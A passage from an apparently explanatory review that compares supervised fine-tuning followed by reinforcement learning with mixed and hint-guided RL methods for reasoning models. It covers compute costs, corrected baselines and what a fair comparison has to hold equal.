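| Training | Operations (×10¹⁹) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
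| SFT alone | 2.4 | 52.2 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 3.6 | 55.6 |
| LUFFY | 6.7 | 46.3 |
| ReLIFT | 8.8 | 48.8 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | about 14 | 57.0 |

The short run is the stronger evidence for SFT-then-RL. It used a little over half of LUFFY's compute and still scored 2.4 points above SRFT. Limozin and colleagues give no compute estimates for SRFT, HPT or Prefix-RFT, so they show a compute saving only over LUFFY and ReLIFT.

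These estimates leave out the cost of using the model after training. Answers from SFT-then-RL were about 5,000 tokens long when reinforcement learning began and about 3,700 by the end of the full run. LUFFY's rollouts averaged about 2,200 tokens during training. A developer who pays per token might accept slightly lower accuracy for shorter answers.

### What the study leaves open

All of the training was in mathematics, on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Both were base models with little training in long reasoning, and such models should benefit most from 46,000 solutions by a strong reasoning model. A model that already reasons well may gain much less from SFT.

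Limozin and colleagues also treat mixing as a replacement for SFT, because the papers proposing mixed methods present it that way. They didn't try mixing after a sound SFT stage, and they accept that it might add some benefit. A policy that has already imitated DeepSeek-R1 has less to learn from the same solutions, but it will still fail every attempt at some problems. Guidance on those problems could help even if LUFFY is a poor substitute for SFT.

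### *MOER* and the old baseline

*MOER* came out six months after the correction and used the same base model and training problems. It reports 49.1 in mathematics for its own method and 48.2 for SFT-then-RL, but the second figure is the uncorrected one. Its scores for SFT-then-RL, SFT, ordinary reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning with an SFT loss match those of Yan and colleagues to the last digit on every benchmark, so *MOER* evidently copied them, although it reran the competing mixed methods.

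Against the corrected baseline, the 0.9-point lead becomes a 7.9-point deficit, and even SFT alone is 3.1 points ahead. The scores come from different laboratories, so the exact difference is uncertain. Their reruns of LUFFY differ by about two points, which is a rough estimate of the effect of setup and much smaller than the 7.9-point deficit.

*MOER* also concludes that SFT-then-RL overfits, based on averages outside mathematics of 59.0 for its own method and 44.8 for the copied baseline. The corrected baseline averaged 59.9, so the comparison no longer supports that conclusion.

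One of its experiments suggests that mixing may have an advantage. On the 2025 AIME, SFT solved slightly more problems than the mixed methods when each model had up to 16 attempts. With 256 attempts, *MOER*'s method and LUFFY solved 66.7% and SFT solved 60.5%. Mixing might preserve more varied ways of solving problems. However, the difference is about two problems out of 30, and the comparison doesn't include SFT-then-RL. Limozin and colleagues measured only single-attempt accuracy, so their results don't show whether mixing helps when models get many attempts.

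### Hints and corrections against SFT-then-RL

With equal computation, PrefixRL scored 12 points higher than SFT-then-RL on the 2025 AIME, but this was a weak version of SFT-then-RL because the SFT stage had only one self-generated solution for each of about 1,000 problems. The policy's entropy fell sharply during SFT and dropped as low as 0.01 during reinforcement learning, so the policy could explore very little. Setlur and colleagues say that avoiding this would eventually require a much larger set of solutions. In the runs by Limozin and colleagues, which used 46,000 solutions from another model, entropy stayed fairly constant. The PrefixRL result therefore suggests that prefixes make better use of a few solutions, but it isn't evidence that they beat SFT when solutions are plentiful.

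MInTRL-Const beat SFT-then-RL in all four settings, though the quality of the SFT stage is hard to judge because Chen and colleagues list training details only for reinforcement learning.

| Training | 1.7B, mathematics | 1.7B, code | 4B, mathematics | 4B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 17.74 | 47.01 | 52.71 | 65.83 |
| SFT-then-RL | 25.21 | 59.88 | 51.84 | 70.81 |
| MInTRL-Proxy | 29.62 | 55.63 | 51.18 | 71.89 |
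| MInTRL-Const | 35.45 | 61.95 | 55.73 | 72.63 |

Mixing beats SFT-then-RL by a large margin only in mathematics with the 1.7B model. On code, SFT-then-RL came within about two points of MInTRL-Const at both sizes, and with the smaller model it beat MInTRL-Proxy by more than four points. Both approaches had the same source of help, since the SFT stage imitated complete solutions from the model that judged and corrected the rollouts. But in mathematics, the 4B policy surpasses that model with GRPO alone, so imitating that model's solutions offered little, and SFT-then-RL ended slightly below plain GRPO.

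Without any SFT, ActGuide-RL did about as well as SFT-then-RL, and it gained more when it started from the same SFT model. However, Ji and colleagues say they weren't trying to beat a comprehensive SFT baseline. The result from the SFT model is more useful because it tests guidance after imitation, which Limozin and colleagues left out. It suggests that guidance and imitation can complement each other, at least for agents that search the web.

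### Guidance before reinforcement learning

A trainer can also use guidance to produce better SFT examples and then run ordinary reinforcement learning. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls its version ReGFT. The trainer shows the model the first 80% of a human solution as a hint and asks for a complete solution in the model's own words. The trainer keeps the correct solutions, removes the hint, and adds correct solutions that the model wrote without help. The model is then fine-tuned on this mixture, which covers only problems that the original model solved less than 25% of the time. The reinforcement learning stage contains no guided samples, so it needs no correction for them.

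Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 4,428 olympiad-level problems, with and without hints. The model solved 68.6% of them within 64 plain attempts and 70.8% within 64 hinted ones. It solved 5.9% of the problems only with hints and another 3.6% only without them, which is a good reason to train on both kinds of solution.

The table shows accuracy after reinforcement learning with DAPO, which skips groups whose rollouts all succeed or all fail. ReFT is the same procedure without hints, so its SFT examples are all solutions the model found alone. BeyondAIME is a set of 100 harder problems.

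| Before RL | Rollouts per problem | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 63.2 | 54.3 | 36.1 |
| ReFT | 16 | 66.2 | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| ReGFT | 16 | 67.0 | 56.7 | 37.4 |
| Nothing | 64 | 67.1 | 60.5 | 39.8 |
| ReFT | 64 | 68.3 | 60.8 | 38.3 |
| ReGFT | 64 | 70.0 | 61.6 | 40.3 |

ReGFT's average gain over plain DAPO fell from 2.5 points with 16 rollouts to 1.5 with 64. Its average advantage over ReFT, which is the part due to hints, rose from 0.7 to 1.5 points. These gains are small compared with the 4.6 points that plain DAPO gained from increasing rollouts from 16 to 64. Wu and colleagues didn't compare ReGFT with mixed methods.

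They also tried SFT on the human solutions, which gave much worse results both before and after reinforcement learning. Qu and colleagues found the same with the same model. SFT did well in the corrected comparison, but with very different models and solutions. The two base models there couldn't already reason at length, and they learned to from DeepSeek-R1's long solutions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct already could, and short human solutions may have taught it to skip steps. Whether SFT-then-RL is a strong baseline therefore depends on who wrote the solutions and what the model can already do.

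### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Both methods should train on the same expert data (the same problems and solutions), and the comparison should report how often each method uses them. In the corrected study, SFT trained on about 138,000 solutions, counting repeats, and LUFFY on 64,000. That difference is fair if repetition is part of the training recipe, but it matters when solutions are scarce. The better method with 1,000 solutions can be the worse one with 46,000, so a thorough test would vary the number.

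A comparison has to count all the compute each method uses, including the SFT stage, failed searches for a useful hint, and the judge's reviews. The full SFT-then-RL run used about twice as much compute as LUFFY, even though both took 500 steps of reinforcement learning. The PrefixRL comparison handles this well because Setlur and colleagues count the sampling that produced the prefixes as part of their method's compute. Accuracy at several compute budgets is more informative than a single score, because the best method may change as the budget grows.

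A fair comparison also requires tuning each method equally. SRFT's low learning rate shows how easily a new method can beat a poorly tuned baseline. A new method can also score too low because it was poorly tuned. Limozin and colleagues kept the original settings for LUFFY and ReLIFT when they moved them to a newer version of verl, and better settings might have raised those scores. Giving every method the same number of trial runs would reduce both problems.

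**Checkpoint selection** should use separate validation problems or a step fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues chose checkpoints using the test benchmarks, which raised their 4B SFT-then-RL model's mathematics score from 50.63 at the end of training to 51.84 but gave MInTRL-Const no gain. This favoured the baseline, but it could just as easily favour a new method whose accuracy fluctuates during training.

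Using equal settings would not have exposed the DeepSpeed bug, because the code didn't do what the settings specified. Limozin and colleagues confirmed the bug by training the same SFT model in a second framework. Repeating at least the baseline in a second framework takes little compute compared with a full set of reinforcement learning runs.

The most useful experiment would run both ordinary and guided reinforcement learning from the base model and from the same well-trained SFT model, for four runs in total. This would separate the value of guidance from the value of imitation. The training problems would also have to be hard enough for the SFT model. In the corrected study, Qwen earned more than 80% of the possible reward as soon as reinforcement learning began, so few groups could have failed completely, and guidance after SFT would have had few chances to help.
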